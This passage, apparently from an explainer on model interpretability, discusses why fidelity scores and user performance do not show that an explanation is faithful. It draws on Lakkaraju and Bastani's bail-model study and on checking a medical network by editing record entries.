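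These results don't count against the faithfulness of the weights. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that how well people perform with an explanation doesn't measure its faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the explanations that highlight punctuation and make better decisions, even though the highlighting showed nothing about the model's reasoning.

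### Trusting the right models

A surrogate can look faithful and still hide what a model uses. To test how this affects trust, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 41 law students whether they would trust a model enough to use it in bail decisions. The model used race and gender, which the students had said such a model should leave out. Each student saw either the model's actual rules or one of three surrogates with fidelities between 97% and 99%.

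Of the students who saw the actual rules, 9% trusted the model, as did 10% of those who saw a surrogate that mentioned race and gender. The other two surrogates mentioned neither, and 70% and 88% of the students who saw them trusted the model. Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but the difference is too large to dismiss as chance. Fidelity cannot explain it, because all three surrogates matched the model about equally well. In their written reasons, the students also focused mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

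Doctors would face a similar difficulty with an explanation that looks wrong. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people cannot reliably tell whether an odd explanation comes from a flawed model or a flawed explanation method. If a surrogate lists asthma as protective, a doctor might blame the surrogate and keep using a dangerous network. The hospital can find out which is at fault by changing only the asthma entry in some patients' records and checking whether the network's predictions change.

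Lakkaraju and Bastani tried something similar with six other students, who could ask for different explanations of the bail model, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one trusted the model. Six people are too few for a reliable rate, but the result suggests that letting people question a model directly may protect them better than a high fidelity score.
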